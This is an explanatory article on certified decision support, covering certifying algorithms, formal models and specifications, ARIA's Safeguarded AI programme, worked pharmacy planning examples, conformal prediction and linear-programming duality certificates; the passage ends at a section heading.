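# Certified decision support: planning tools whose recommendations carry checkable guarantees

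## What a certified recommendation is

Certified decision support is planning software that delivers each recommendation with a proof that it meets a stated requirement. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the situation, and a second program, usually much simpler, can check the proof. The idea draws on research into algorithms that supply evidence for their answers and on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a program or machine will behave. Its proponents intend it for fields such as drug supply, electricity grids and clinical trials, where a bad plan is costly or dangerous and nobody can redo the computer's work by hand.

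A hospital pharmacy has five deliveries to make this afternoon and five drivers, each with time for one trip. Deliveries 1, 2 and 3 contain controlled drugs, which only drivers A and B are cleared to carry. Any driver may take deliveries 4 and 5. The planning tool recommends that A take delivery 1, B delivery 2, C delivery 4 and D delivery 5. It leaves delivery 3 unassigned and reports that no plan could complete more than four deliveries. A pharmacist might well doubt that, since driver E is idle.

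The plan comes with a list of four names: driver A, driver B, delivery 4 and delivery 5. Every permitted pairing of a driver with a delivery includes at least one of these names, because deliveries 1 to 3 can go only with A or B. A plan can use each driver and each delivery only once, so each of its pairings uses up at least one listed name, and no plan can have more than four pairings. The recommended plan has four, so no plan is better. A program can confirm this without searching for a plan. It checks that each of the sixteen permitted pairings includes a listed name, and that the plan uses only permitted pairings, repeats no driver or delivery, and has as many pairings as the list has names. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) proves the general rule behind such lists.

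The table of who may carry what and the rule of one trip each make up the *formal model*, a mathematical description of the possible states, the available actions and what each action can lead to. The *specification* is the precise statement of what a recommendation must achieve or avoid in the model. Here it requires a permissible plan that no other permissible plan beats. The *guarantee* is the claim that the recommendation meets the specification in the model, under listed assumptions. The four names are the *certificate*, the data that an independent program, the *checker*, can use to confirm the guarantee.

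Suppose that driver C obtained clearance for controlled drugs this morning and nobody updated the table. All five deliveries could go out, with A, B and C carrying the controlled drugs and D and E the rest. The checker still correctly accepts the certificate, because the guarantee concerns only the table. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for users to rely on an accepted certificate: the checker and the machine it runs on, the model, and the specification. It excludes the program that found the plan, so users no longer have to trust the most complicated piece of software, but they still have to trust the clearance table. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of a British research programme, expects that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will have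 to audit.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

With thirty drivers and thirty deliveries, there are about 2.65 × 10³² ways to give every driver a delivery. Good algorithms avoid trying them all, but they are intricate, and intricate programs have bugs. The check barely changes, since it only compares each permitted pairing, of which there are at most 900, with the list. The certificate records the search's result in a form that can be checked without repeating the search.

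An algorithm that outputs a certificate with every answer is a *certifying algorithm*. In the notation of McConnell and colleagues, the user supplies an input *x* and receives an answer *y* and a certificate *w*, and the checker accepts the triple (*x*, *y*, *w*) only if *w* proves that *y* is a correct answer for *x*. They also require that a person be able to see why *w* proves this. Their teaching example is the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured red and green so that every link joins a red point to a green one. If such a colouring exists, it is the certificate. Otherwise, the certificate is a closed loop with an odd number of links, which cannot be coloured this way because the colours would have to alternate around the loop and the starting point would need both. The user has to follow only this short argument, not the harder theorem that every uncolourable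 network contains such a loop, which matters to the algorithm's designer.

The modern interest in certificates owes something to a bug in LEDA, a library of algorithms that Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher had started. In 1991 the library gained a program to test whether a network can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. Two years later a researcher sent them a network that the program had said could not be drawn this way, along with a drawing that showed it could. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) recounts that finding the bug took days. The program had always supplied a drawing when it answered yes. After this, its developers made it justify a no as well, by identifying a part of the network that cannot be drawn without crossings.

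A checker can be much shorter than the program it checks. LEDA's program for finding the largest set of non-overlapping pairs, a more general version of the delivery problem, has 280 lines, while its checker has 26. For the flat-drawing test, McConnell and colleagues count 900 lines for the program and 130 for the checker. But whether checking is easy depends on the problem and on whether someone has found a suitable certificate. In their survey, McConnell and colleagues know of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, but of no certificate for the standard task of finding the set of links with the lowest total weight whose removal splits a network in two. They also prove that a checker for a priority queue, a data structure that keeps returning the smallest item it holds, must do about as much work as the queue if it is to catch every error immediately.

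Short checkers can be wrong too. Alkassar and colleagues point out that the published version of LEDA's 26-line checker did not test whether the answer was a valid set of pairs. In the pharmacy, that omission would let the checker accept a plan that sends driver A on two trips at once. The researchers rewrote the checker in C and proved it correct with automated tools, which is realistic for a program that short. The checker also has to take the clearance table from the pharmacy's records. If it used the planning tool's copy, it would not detect a bug that had altered that copy.

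### Three things people call "certified"

Proving a program correct establishes, before anyone uses it, that every valid input will get a right answer. Strictly speaking, such a proof must also cover the compiler, the operating system and the processor, and it requires a programming language with a formally defined meaning. A certificate, by contrast, covers only one answer, but the checker can stay the same even if the planning tool is secret, runs on a rented server, or is an AI system that its makers revise every week.

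A program with a correctness proof always produces a correct plan, but a certifying tool with a bug can produce one that the checker rejects. The pharmacist then has no certified plan while a van waits, so anyone who builds such a tool needs a fallback. McConnell and colleagues show that a program with a formal correctness proof can be made certifying by attaching its text, the proof and a record of the run to every answer (with a weaker form of certificate where some inputs are invalid). They admit that this isn't practical, but it establishes that certifying answers is never harder in principle than proving the program correct.

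Regulators use "certified" in a third sense. Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices need an authority's approval, which rests on a judgement about the whole product and its use. A regulator can approve a planning tool that outputs no proofs, and software that no regulator has examined can produce a plan with a valid certificate. The seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, has a proof about its code, and Ammann reports that it withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But that proof would not reveal an outdated clearance table in a pharmacist's planning software running on seL4. In certified decision support, "certified" refers to the proof about the individual recommendation.

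Decision support leaves the action to a person. Ammann describes a planning tool "whose recommendations come with checkable guarantees relative to a formal model" and discusses it alongside automatic control. In automatic control, a main controller acts directly, a *runtime monitor* compares incoming observations with the model's assumptions, a backup controller stands ready, and the certificate covers the three together. Barring an equipment fault, the system takes the action in the proof. Relying on a person weakens the link between proof and outcome, because people do not always follow advice, as with pilots and collision warnings. If the pharmacist keeps driver B back for emergencies, only three deliveries can go out, and the guarantee of four no longer applies. But a person may also be the only one able to notice that the model is wrong, for example if the pharmacist remembers that driver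 C got clearance this morning.

### World model, safety specification and verifier

Much current work on such tools borrows its vocabulary from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. The proposal has three parts. The *world model* describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, and corresponds to the formal model. The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* provides the guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

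"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades the world model, the specification and the verifier by how much safety each would provide if it worked. At level 0 for world models, there is no model and the assumptions are implicit in the training data. At level 3, human experts have fully audited the model, and at level 5 the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. Specifications range from none at level 0 to a complete encoding of everything people might want at level 7. Hand-written rules for limited properties, such as the delivery plan's, are at level 3. Verifiers range from level 0 to level 10. The lower levels are forms of testing, level 9 gives a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for a person to read. According to the paper, strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above.

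This framework's terms differ from those used so far in two ways that matter in practice. Its verifier produces the guarantee, which is the hard part, while a checker only accepts or rejects one. Dalrymple and colleagues also rely on this difference in difficulty, comparing it to finding a needle in a haystack versus recognising one, and they put a proof checker at a few hundred lines. Their notion of a guarantee is also wider, since it includes risk estimates that converge on the truth given unlimited computing time. Such an estimate may be useful, but it gives a planner who has to decide by four o'clock nothing that a checker could confirm.

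The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. No checker can test this, because it is a claim about the world. An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated for any such model. The paper answers that a model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe rests on assumptions about the world, which a model at least makes explicit. That is a fair reply to someone who prefers testing, but it does not show that an adequate model exists for any given task. The paper's examples differ enormously in this respect. One is the translation of computer code, where the specification is that the old and new programs behave alike. Another is medical diagnosis, for which the paper calls for a model of the human body. Planning problems in logistics lie somewhere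 between these two, and exactly where has to be determined empirically.

### The ARIA programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government, set up a £59m programme to build AI with such guarantees. Its founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, February 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper", in which AI systems would help experts build a model and specifications, then search for proofs that another AI system stays within them. By its end, the programme was to show decision-support tools or automatic controllers that performed better than existing operations and were more robust, in at least one narrow field where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds.

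ARIA scheduled work on applications early so that users' needs could shape the tools. Its August 2024 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI*, offered £5.4m to about ten teams for a first phase lasting until March 2026. The teams were to interview users, draft models and specifications by hand, and collect data or simulators. A second phase of a little over £8m would then take two to four of them towards a working product, and ARIA hoped that at least one operator would be using such a product for real work by 2028. It wanted applications in fields that science already understands, where the difficulty comes from the number of interacting parts and current practice offers a baseline for comparison. Its list included supply chains for vaccines and drugs but left out verified software, on the grounds that experts already believed it possible and valuable.

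ARIA abandoned the plan in two steps. In November 2025 it stopped selecting a team that was to receive £18m for specialised machine learning. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the needed abilities anyway. He had a formally verified firewall in mind as the new test case. In the first half of 2026 ARIA dropped the second phase of applications, let the first-phase projects run to completion, and turned to cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing powerful AI than an open chat service, on the assumption that developers might hold back their riskiest models, but developers had not done so.

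Neither explanation includes a failed pilot, so the change of course is weak evidence against certified decision support. The choice of verified software as the new target is more informative. When ARIA set verified software aside in 2024, it observed that the world model in such problems is implicit in the specification. The programme has thus moved from problems in which somebody must first describe a supply chain or a power grid correctly to problems in which that step nearly disappears. The stated motive was urgency, but the move also postpones the hardest part of the original plan.

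Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, still includes certified decision support in the May 2026 thesis as something to attempt once the tools have matured, and lists vaccine and drug supply among the possible fields. The programme finishes at the end of 2027, so there is little time for this, and Ammann leaves open whether another call for applications that year is warranted. In December 2026, the open call on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page was for security-critical software with machine-checked proofs.

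The first-phase teams have published little. The fullest account comes from the supply-chain project, which the start-up HASH runs with computer scientists at the University of Oxford. HASH's *Towards Self-healing Supply Chains* covers the work of 2025: more than a hundred interviews with over 80 professionals at more than 40 biopharmaceutical companies, a library of supply-chain processes turned into mathematical models, synthetic data, and a search with industry partners for pilot projects. The work listed does not include a certified recommendation. The interviews showed that planners often keep the logic of their decisions in their heads and settle trade-offs informally in meetings, so somebody still has to extract the specification a certificate needs and write it down.

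HASH has continued its work since the change of course. In a notebook hosted by the research lab Ink & Switch, Dei Vilkinsons of HASH presents Petrinaut, an open-source library for modelling supply chains, which now runs inside HASH's commercial platform. The notebook uses the example of a delayed vaccine shipment whose container is warming up. Vilkinsons treats waste, delay and cost as things to minimise, and puts rules such as never delivering a batch that has failed its quality assessment in the safety specification. The notebook describes this only in words, without a worked model or a certificate.

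The University of Birmingham's research register lists *Safeguarded AI TA3*, an active drug manufacturing project with AstraZeneca that runs to November 2027. That is well past the planned end of the first phase and would fit the extensions ARIA was considering for its strongest teams, though neither ARIA nor the university makes the connection. There seems to be no public account of results for radio networks. Outsiders therefore cannot yet compare a certified plan from the programme with what planners do today, although the 2024 call was designed to make that comparison possible.

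## Writing the model and wording the guarantee

Before a tool can certify anything, someone has to write the model and the specification, and the kind of model they choose limits what the tool can guarantee. As Dalrymple and colleagues note, the right level of detail depends on the specification and on how people will use the tool, and a more abstract model can make proofs easier but predictions less accurate.

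### Kinds of model

A *linear program* describes a decision as a set of quantities to choose. Suppose a pharmacy needs at least 100 vials of a drug. Supplier A charges £10 a vial but has only 60, and supplier B charges £12. If *a* and *b* are the amounts to buy from each, the task is to minimise 10*a* + 12*b*, subject to *a* + *b* ≥ 100, *a* ≤ 60 and *a*, *b* ≥ 0. The answer is 60 vials from A and 40 from B, for £1,080.

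Lecture notes from Columbia University list four assumptions behind this format. Proportionality means that ten vials cost ten times as much as one. Additivity means that decisions affect each other only through the constraints. Divisibility allows fractions of a vial, and certainty means that the modeller knows every price and quantity. Volume discounts violate proportionality. When that happens, a linear program is either inappropriate or only an approximation, according to SMU's *The LP Model*. A textbook chapter from Texas A&M University (2023) adds the more basic condition that the variables and constraints are appropriate. For example, if the modeller leaves out fridge space, the tool may recommend an order that is provably the cheapest under the model but too large for the fridge.

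An *integer program* restricts some of the quantities to whole numbers, so it can also represent yes-or-no decisions with variables that can only be 0 or 1. The plan for the five deliveries can use one such variable for each of the sixteen permitted pairings. A volume discount can use a variable that equals 1 when the order is large enough. Integer programs are generally harder to solve. In their basic form, they also still require certainty, so a modeller can add variables for each week of the year but must enter next month's demand as a known number.

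*Action-based planning models* are better suited to tasks where the order of steps matters. A state is a list of facts. Each action has preconditions, which are the facts it requires, and effects, which are the facts it adds or removes. In an example from *Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024), a person in a locked home wants to be outside with the keys. Unlocking the door requires having the keys, so the plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave. These models can be very compact. In another example from the same work, a single rule for loading containers onto trucks stands for 45 million possible actions when there are 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations. According to *Model-Based AI planning and Execution Systems for Robotics* (2025), almost all planners of this type accept models in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which dates from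 a 1998 competition.

The classical version of these models requires complete knowledge of the starting state, gives each action exactly one outcome, has no explicit time, and lets nothing change unless the planner acts. Patients could not use up a drug in such a model unless the modeller represented their use as one of the planner's actions. *AI Planning* (Chen, Verma and colleagues, 2024) also describes the closed-world assumption, under which any fact missing from the list counts as false. This errs on the side of caution when driver C's clearance is missing, but if nobody has entered the recall of a faulty batch, the planner treats the batch as sound. Extensions of PDDL add numbers, durations, probabilities and continuous processes.

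In a *Markov decision process* (MDP), an action can have several possible outcomes with known probabilities. Chen and colleagues define an MDP by its states, its actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each such step, and the states in which the process ends. The solution is a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state, so it covers whichever outcome occurs. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. A drug that has been scarce for ten weeks is therefore as likely to arrive next week as one scarce for a single week, unless the modeller includes the number of weeks in the state. Doing so multiplies the number of states. A basic MDP also requires the user to know the current state. *Partially observable* MDPs remove this requirement but are much harder to solve.

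None of these formats, in its basic form, describes something like the warming vaccine container in HASH's notebook. For that, a modeller needs a *hybrid system*, which combines continuous change, described by differential equations, with discrete events such as a cooling unit switching on. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) presents a logic for stating and proving properties of such systems. Suppose a container at 5°C stands in a room at 25°C, and its temperature *x* rises each hour at a rate of a tenth of the remaining difference. The claim that it stays at or below 8°C for an hour and a half is then:

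*x* = 5 ∧ *t* = 0 → [*x*′ = 0.1(25 − *x*), *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ 1.5] *x* ≤ 8

The square brackets contain the time limit and the equations for temperature and time. They mean that whatever follows them holds throughout every possible run. The claim is true because the container reaches about 7.8°C after 90 minutes.

The logic is so expressive that no algorithm can settle every question about hybrid systems. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (2026) shows that the logic can still prove every true claim of a certain type about which states a system can reach, provided the claim is robust, meaning roughly that tiny disturbances would not make it false. In practice, this favours specifications with some margin. The basic logic also has no probabilities, so it cannot express a one-in-a-hundred chance that the cooling unit breaks down.

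Ammann wants the British programme to develop a common language for expressing and combining all these kinds of model, because choosing just one would limit the possible applications. For now, a builder usually has to decide which features matter most. It helps to write the specification in plain words first, then pick the simplest kind of model that can express it. "Buy what we need as cheaply as possible" may need only a linear program. "Keep the risk of running out below one in ten, whatever happens along the way" needs an MDP because it involves chance and repeated decisions.

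### The pharmacy example

A hospital pharmacy stocks a drug whose manufacturer has suspended regular deliveries. The model has four states. In "full", the pharmacy has its normal stock but deliveries are still suspended. In "low", the stock has fallen below a set level. In "out", none is left, and in "resupplied", regular deliveries have resumed. The pharmacist has a choice only in "low", where they can wait or place an express order with another supplier.

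| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Carry on | Resupplied 0.6, low 0.4 |
| Low | Wait | Resupplied 0.5, low 0.3, out 0.2 |
| Low | Express order | Full 0.95, out 0.05 |
| Out or resupplied | None | The process ends |

The tool recommends placing an express order whenever stock is low. Let *p* be the probability that stock starting at "low" eventually runs out under this policy. The order fails with probability 0.05. Otherwise the stock is full again, and with probability 0.4 it later returns to "low", where the risk is again *p*. So *p* = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 × *p*, which gives *p* = 0.05/0.62, or about 8.1%. If the pharmacist always waits, the risk *w* satisfies *w* = 0.2 + 0.3*w*, so *w* is about 28.6%.

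Real shortages are much messier. Amiri, Chicoine and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Drug Shortage Pharmacists Using Attention-Guided Dynamic Decomposition*, interviewed four pharmacists at different American medical centres and built a simulation with 19 drugs. It tracks each drug's stock and weekly use, and divides the first by the second to get the number of weeks left. The simulated pharmacist can take twelve actions, including auditing the stock, restricting who may receive the drug, switching suppliers and making emergency purchases. Real pharmacists never see the exact state of the supply, because their information is noisy and late, and suppliers keep changing delivery dates without making them more accurate.

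In the four-state model, "low" could mean two weeks' supply or two days'. The model assumes that the pharmacist always knows the state and cannot restrict use. It also treats express orders as free, although Amiri and colleagues describe emergency purchases as expensive. Starting from "low", the recommended policy places about 1.6 express orders on average, so a model that included prices might well recommend a different policy.

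Adding all this detail takes effort and can also make exhaustive planning infeasible. Amiri and colleagues consider it infeasible over a long period even for 19 drugs, and a hospital may use more than a thousand. Their simulated pharmacist, like the people they interviewed, plans carefully only for the few most urgent drugs and monitors the rest. A certified tool designed this way could give guarantees for the drugs it selected, but the proof would not cover the selection itself unless the builder modelled that too.

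### A template for guarantees

Most of the guarantees discussed here fit one sentence: for every input in a stated range, if the listed assumptions hold, following the recommendation achieves the specification with at least a stated probability. For the pharmacy, this becomes:

*Whether stock is full or low at the start, if the model's probabilities are correct and the pharmacist always knows the current state, placing an express order every time stock is low prevents the drug from running out before regular deliveries resume, with probability at least 0.9.*

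The guarantee is true in the model, and small changes to its wording affect how high it can be. The chance of success is 96.8% when stock starts full and 91.9% when it starts low, so a guarantee that holds "whether stock is full or low" can be no higher than 91.9%. If nine in ten shortages began with full stock, the guarantee could be 96% on average, but a pharmacist who started with low stock would still have less than a 92% chance.

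The guarantee also requires the pharmacist to follow the recommendations "every time". A pharmacist who places the first recommended express order but waits if stock falls again faces a risk of 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.286, or about 15.9%, which exceeds the promised limit. A guarantee about a policy covers a whole series of decisions, and the tool should make this clear when it displays only the next one.

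Changing the specification can reverse the advice. Suppose the pharmacist asks the tool to maximize the probability that regular deliveries resume within two steps, starting from "low". Waiting achieves this with probability 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.65. An express order uses up one step and then has a 0.6 chance, so it achieves only 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. The tool would now recommend waiting, and its proof would be valid. But an express order from another supplier would hardly delay the manufacturer. The model leaves out any chance that regular deliveries resume while the express order is on its way, which makes ordering look worse than it is when the specification has a deadline.

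In the formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues, a specification assigns each combination of policy and model a number between 0 and 1, and the policy is acceptable if the number falls in a permitted range. For the pharmacy, the number is the probability of avoiding "out", and the permitted range is 0.9 to 1. For the five deliveries, the number is 1 if the plan satisfies the specification and 0 if it does not.

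### Different promises from the same model

The pharmacy model supports several kinds of promise, and they do not all favour the same policy.

| Policy | Risk of running out, starting low | Risk of running out, starting full |
|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 28.6% | 11.4% |
| One express order, then wait | 15.9% | 6.3% |
| Express order whenever low | 8.1% | 3.2% |

The simplest guarantee is that a plan meets specified constraints. If the hospital allows only one express order per shortage, the middle policy complies but the recommended one does not. "The drug never runs out" is also a constraint, but no policy can guarantee it, because both actions in "low" carry some risk.

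A promise that no policy is better can reassure readers too much, because the best policy may still carry a high risk. The recommended policy has the lowest risk of any in the model. But if express orders failed a quarter of the time, its risk would be 35.7% and waiting would be best. The tool could then certify waiting as optimal, even though the drug would run out in nearly three shortages out of ten. The promise also covers only the actions listed in the model, and restricting use, which is not listed, might be better than either policy.

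Finding the best plan can take too long, so many planning programs settle for one that may not be the best. Chen and colleagues explain that the search method A* always finds the lowest-cost plan if its estimates of the remaining cost are never too high, whereas greedy best-first search tends to be faster but has no such guarantee. Weighted A* is a compromise that multiplies the same estimates by a chosen factor and returns a plan that costs at most that factor times the minimum. The wording of such a guarantee should specify whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio. For example, the risk of placing one express order and then waiting is within eight percentage points of the lowest possible risk, but it is also almost twice as high.

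A worst-case guarantee covers a range of models. Suppose the pharmacy knows only that express orders fail between 5% and 10% of the time. At a 10% failure rate, the recommended policy has a 15.6% risk, so the tool can guarantee a risk of at most 16% over the whole range, but not the original bound of 10%. Whether the range is right must be judged separately, from the data behind it.

The original guarantee limits the probability of harm. Of the three policies in the table, only the recommended one meets a 10% limit, while a 20% limit would also allow a single express order. The limit treats running out for a day the same as running out for a month, because the model has one state for both. It also applies to one shortage at a time. If twenty independent shortages all start from "low", and the pharmacist follows the advice in every one, the chance that at least one drug runs out is about 81%.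 A hospital that wants few shortages of any kind needs a specification that covers all its drugs together.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Ammann suggests specifications that limit the probability of a harmful outcome relative to doing nothing. This could mean comparing averages or comparing individual cases. The drug runs out in 8.1% of shortages under the recommended policy and in 28.6% if the pharmacist always waits, so on average the policy reduces harm by 20.5 percentage points. The case-by-case comparison counts the shortages in which the drug runs out under the policy but would have lasted if the pharmacist had waited, perhaps because the express parcel got lost just before a regular delivery.

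The pharmacy model cannot determine the second number because it gives the risk under each policy, but not whether the policies would fail in the same shortages. The policy could make things worse in anywhere from no shortages, if it fails only when waiting would also have failed, to 8.1% of them, if it fails only when waiting would have worked. The tool can therefore certify that the policy makes things worse in at most one shortage in ten, but not in at most one in twenty.

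Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that the case-by-case comparison reveals harm that averages miss. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by the second, 10% of the total, would have lived without it. Doctors prefer the first, but an algorithm given only survival rates cannot distinguish them. Richens and colleagues therefore require a causal model that determines what would have happened to the same patient under a default action, such as a placebo or standard care. They prove that the average improvement over the default equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. The pharmacy's 20.5 points could therefore be pure benefit, or a benefit of 28.6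 points minus a harm of 8.1.

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that nobody can observe what happens to one patient under two treatments, so even a randomised trial yields only upper and lower limits on this kind of harm. They also show that case-by-case comparisons can form a cycle. In their hypothetical tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for at least half of patients, weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for at least half, and no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for at least two thirds. Someone who started with no treatment and switched whenever the new option helped at least as many patients as it harmed would end up with weak antibiotics, which are worse than no treatment for most patients. Comparing averages cannot produce a cycle, because each treatment has a single average score. If the six possible outcomes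 score from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects, all three treatments average 3.5.

Comparing averages is usually more practical for a certified tool, since an ordinary MDP is enough to prove the result. But it lets one patient's gain offset another's loss, and it depends on how someone scores the outcomes. If harm to individuals matters in its own right, the tool can still certify a limit that assumes the least favourable pairing, as with the pharmacy's 8.1%. Either way, the wording should name the baseline. Doing nothing is a weak baseline, because a real pharmacist would rarely just wait. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) uses a more demanding one, the expert without the tool, and counts harm when an expert who would have been right alone gives a worse answer with the tool.

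### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a statistical guarantee without a formal model of the situation. It turns the output of any prediction program into a range, or a set of answers, that contains the truth at a chosen rate. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) describes the common "split" version, which uses some past cases to build the predictor and others to measure its errors.

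Suppose the pharmacy has a program that predicts delivery dates, and has set aside 99 past deliveries that were not used to build it. The pharmacy calculates how many days each prediction was off and sorts the errors by size. If the 90th smallest is four days, then a delivery predicted for the 10th gets a range from the 6th to the 14th. Such ranges contain the true date at least 90% of the time if the new delivery is *exchangeable* with the old ones, which means that every ordering of the 100 deliveries is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, and so has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest of the other 99. A poor predictor makes the range wider but does not invalidate the guarantee. With only eight past deliveries, the method would need the ninth smallest of eight errors, which does not exist, so the range has to be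 unlimited for the guarantee to hold.

A checker could recompute the range from the pharmacy's records, but it could not establish exchangeability, which means roughly that new cases resemble old ones. That assumption is doubtful in a drug shortage, because suppliers' dates shift with disruptions further up the supply chain, as Amiri and colleagues report. Conformal prediction avoids the risk of a wrong formal model, but it depends on this assumption.

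Its guarantee also differs from the template because it holds on average over cases, not for every input. Barber and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. This could happen if 4% of patients were under 25 and the predictions were right for 99% of the others. A 24-year-old who was told "95%" would be badly misled. The pharmacy's guarantee holds separately for "full" and "low", but it too treats all shortages in the same state alike, which relies on the assumption that the state contains everything relevant.

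Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Barber and colleagues restate an earlier proof that if a method guarantees a given accuracy for each individual case, whatever the data are like, its ranges must have infinite average length, except for cases whose exact features recur. They also prove that, to guarantee 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, no method can do essentially better than requiring 99.5% accuracy overall, which usually makes the ranges very wide. More useful guarantees are possible for a limited collection of groups, such as patients similar to the one in question.

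A guarantee about the average miss rate also limits how many cases can have a high one. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) derives such limits using standard inequalities. The simplest limit is that if predicted ranges miss the true value 5% of the time overall, at most 10% of cases can have a miss rate of 50% or more, though this does not identify which cases.

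The usual promise averages over the past data as well. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, tested this with a program that sorts images of colon tissue into nine types. They repeatedly calibrated it on small samples of past cases, aiming for sets of answers that contain the truth 90% of the time. With ten cases per sample, 19% of the calibrations produced sets that contained the truth less than 85% of the time. Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. With ten cases, the recipe uses the largest of the ten errors, and the chance that all ten fall among the smallest 85% of possible errors is 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. With 200 cases per sample, the shortfall disappeared. A hospital that calibrates its tool once relies on a single sample, so it should ask how large that sample was.

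Conformal ranges can still be useful in planning. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (2025) shows that someone who wants to avoid bad outcomes, and knows only how often the range contains the truth, should pick the action with the best worst case within the range. If a pharmacy's stock lasts until the 12th and the delivery may come as late as the 14th, the pharmacy may need to order now. With a 90% range, the chosen action does at least as well as its worst case within the range in at least 90% of cases on average.

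That average can hide a dangerous recommendation. A tool might advise waiting in 90 shortages and be right every time, but advise an express order in ten others and be wrong in five. It would be right 95% of the time overall, but only half the time when it advises ordering. *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) therefore requires the promised rate to hold separately for each recommended action. This is harder than protecting groups chosen in advance, because the ranges determine which action each case gets, so adjusting them moves cases between groups. On two real data sets, the method substantially reduced failures for individual actions while its advice remained competitive in usefulness.

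The action can also change the outcome. *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions* (2026) handles this by giving each available action its own range of likely outcomes. But past records contain only the outcome of the action someone took. If a pharmacy has placed express orders only in its worst shortages, its records are a poor guide to how well express orders would work in an ordinary shortage.

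## Certifying that a plan works and that none is better

A recommended plan is the best one if it satisfies the constraints and no other plan that satisfies them is better. A program can check the first condition by testing the plan against each constraint. The second condition requires a proof because it covers every other plan, and there are usually far too many to list.

### Multipliers for linear programs

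Suppose a hospital pharmacy makes two medicines. One batch of the first is enough for three patients, and one batch of the second for two. Tomorrow the pharmacy has room for four batches in total and six hours of a technician's time. The first medicine takes an hour a batch and the second three hours, and there are ingredients for only three batches of the first. If *x* and *y* are the numbers of batches, the task is to maximise 3*x* + 2*y*, subject to:

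*x* + *y* ≤ 4 (room)
*x* + 3*y* ≤ 6 (technician's time)
*x* ≤ 3 (ingredients)

The tool recommends three batches of the first medicine and one of the second, enough for 11 patients. Its certificate consists of the multipliers 2, 0 and 1, one for each constraint. Multiplying the first constraint by 2 gives 2*x* + 2*y* ≤ 8, and adding the third gives 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11. Every plan that satisfies the constraints also satisfies this inequality, so no plan can treat more than 11 patients. The checker only has to add the multiplied constraints and confirm that no multiplier is negative, since a negative one would reverse its inequality.

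The same method can prove that a request is impossible. If a doctor insists on treating 12 patients, the new constraint is 3*x* + 2*y* ≥ 12. Combining this with 3*x* + 2*y* ≤ 11 gives 0 ≥ 1, so no plan satisfies all four constraints.

Finding the multipliers is itself a linear program, the *dual* of the original. Here the dual is to minimise 4*a* + 6*b* + 3*c*, the right-hand side of the combined constraints, over non-negative numbers *a*, *b* and *c*. These must satisfy *a* + *b* + *c* = 3 and *a* + 3*b* = 2, so that the left-hand side is 3*x* + 2*y*. The duality theorem states that if a linear program has a best solution, so does its dual, and the two have the same value. Any best plan therefore has multipliers that prove no plan is better, though there may be more than one set. In this example, 0, 2/3 and 7/3 also prove the limit of 11.

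The rough argument starts from the constraints that have no slack left at the best plan. If no combination of them produced the objective, Farkas' lemma would give a direction in which the score rises without breaking any of them. A small step in that direction would improve on the best plan, which is impossible, so the combination must exist. *Verifying Integer Programming Results* (Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy, 2016) adds that if all the numbers in the model are whole numbers or fractions, the multipliers can be too, so a checker can do the arithmetic exactly.

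The four names that certified the delivery plan are a proof of this kind. Each stands for a constraint, such as "driver A makes at most one trip", with a multiplier of 1. Multipliers are enough for that problem, even though it involves whole numbers, because it has a special structure that most whole-number problems lack.

### Why whole-number decisions need longer proofs

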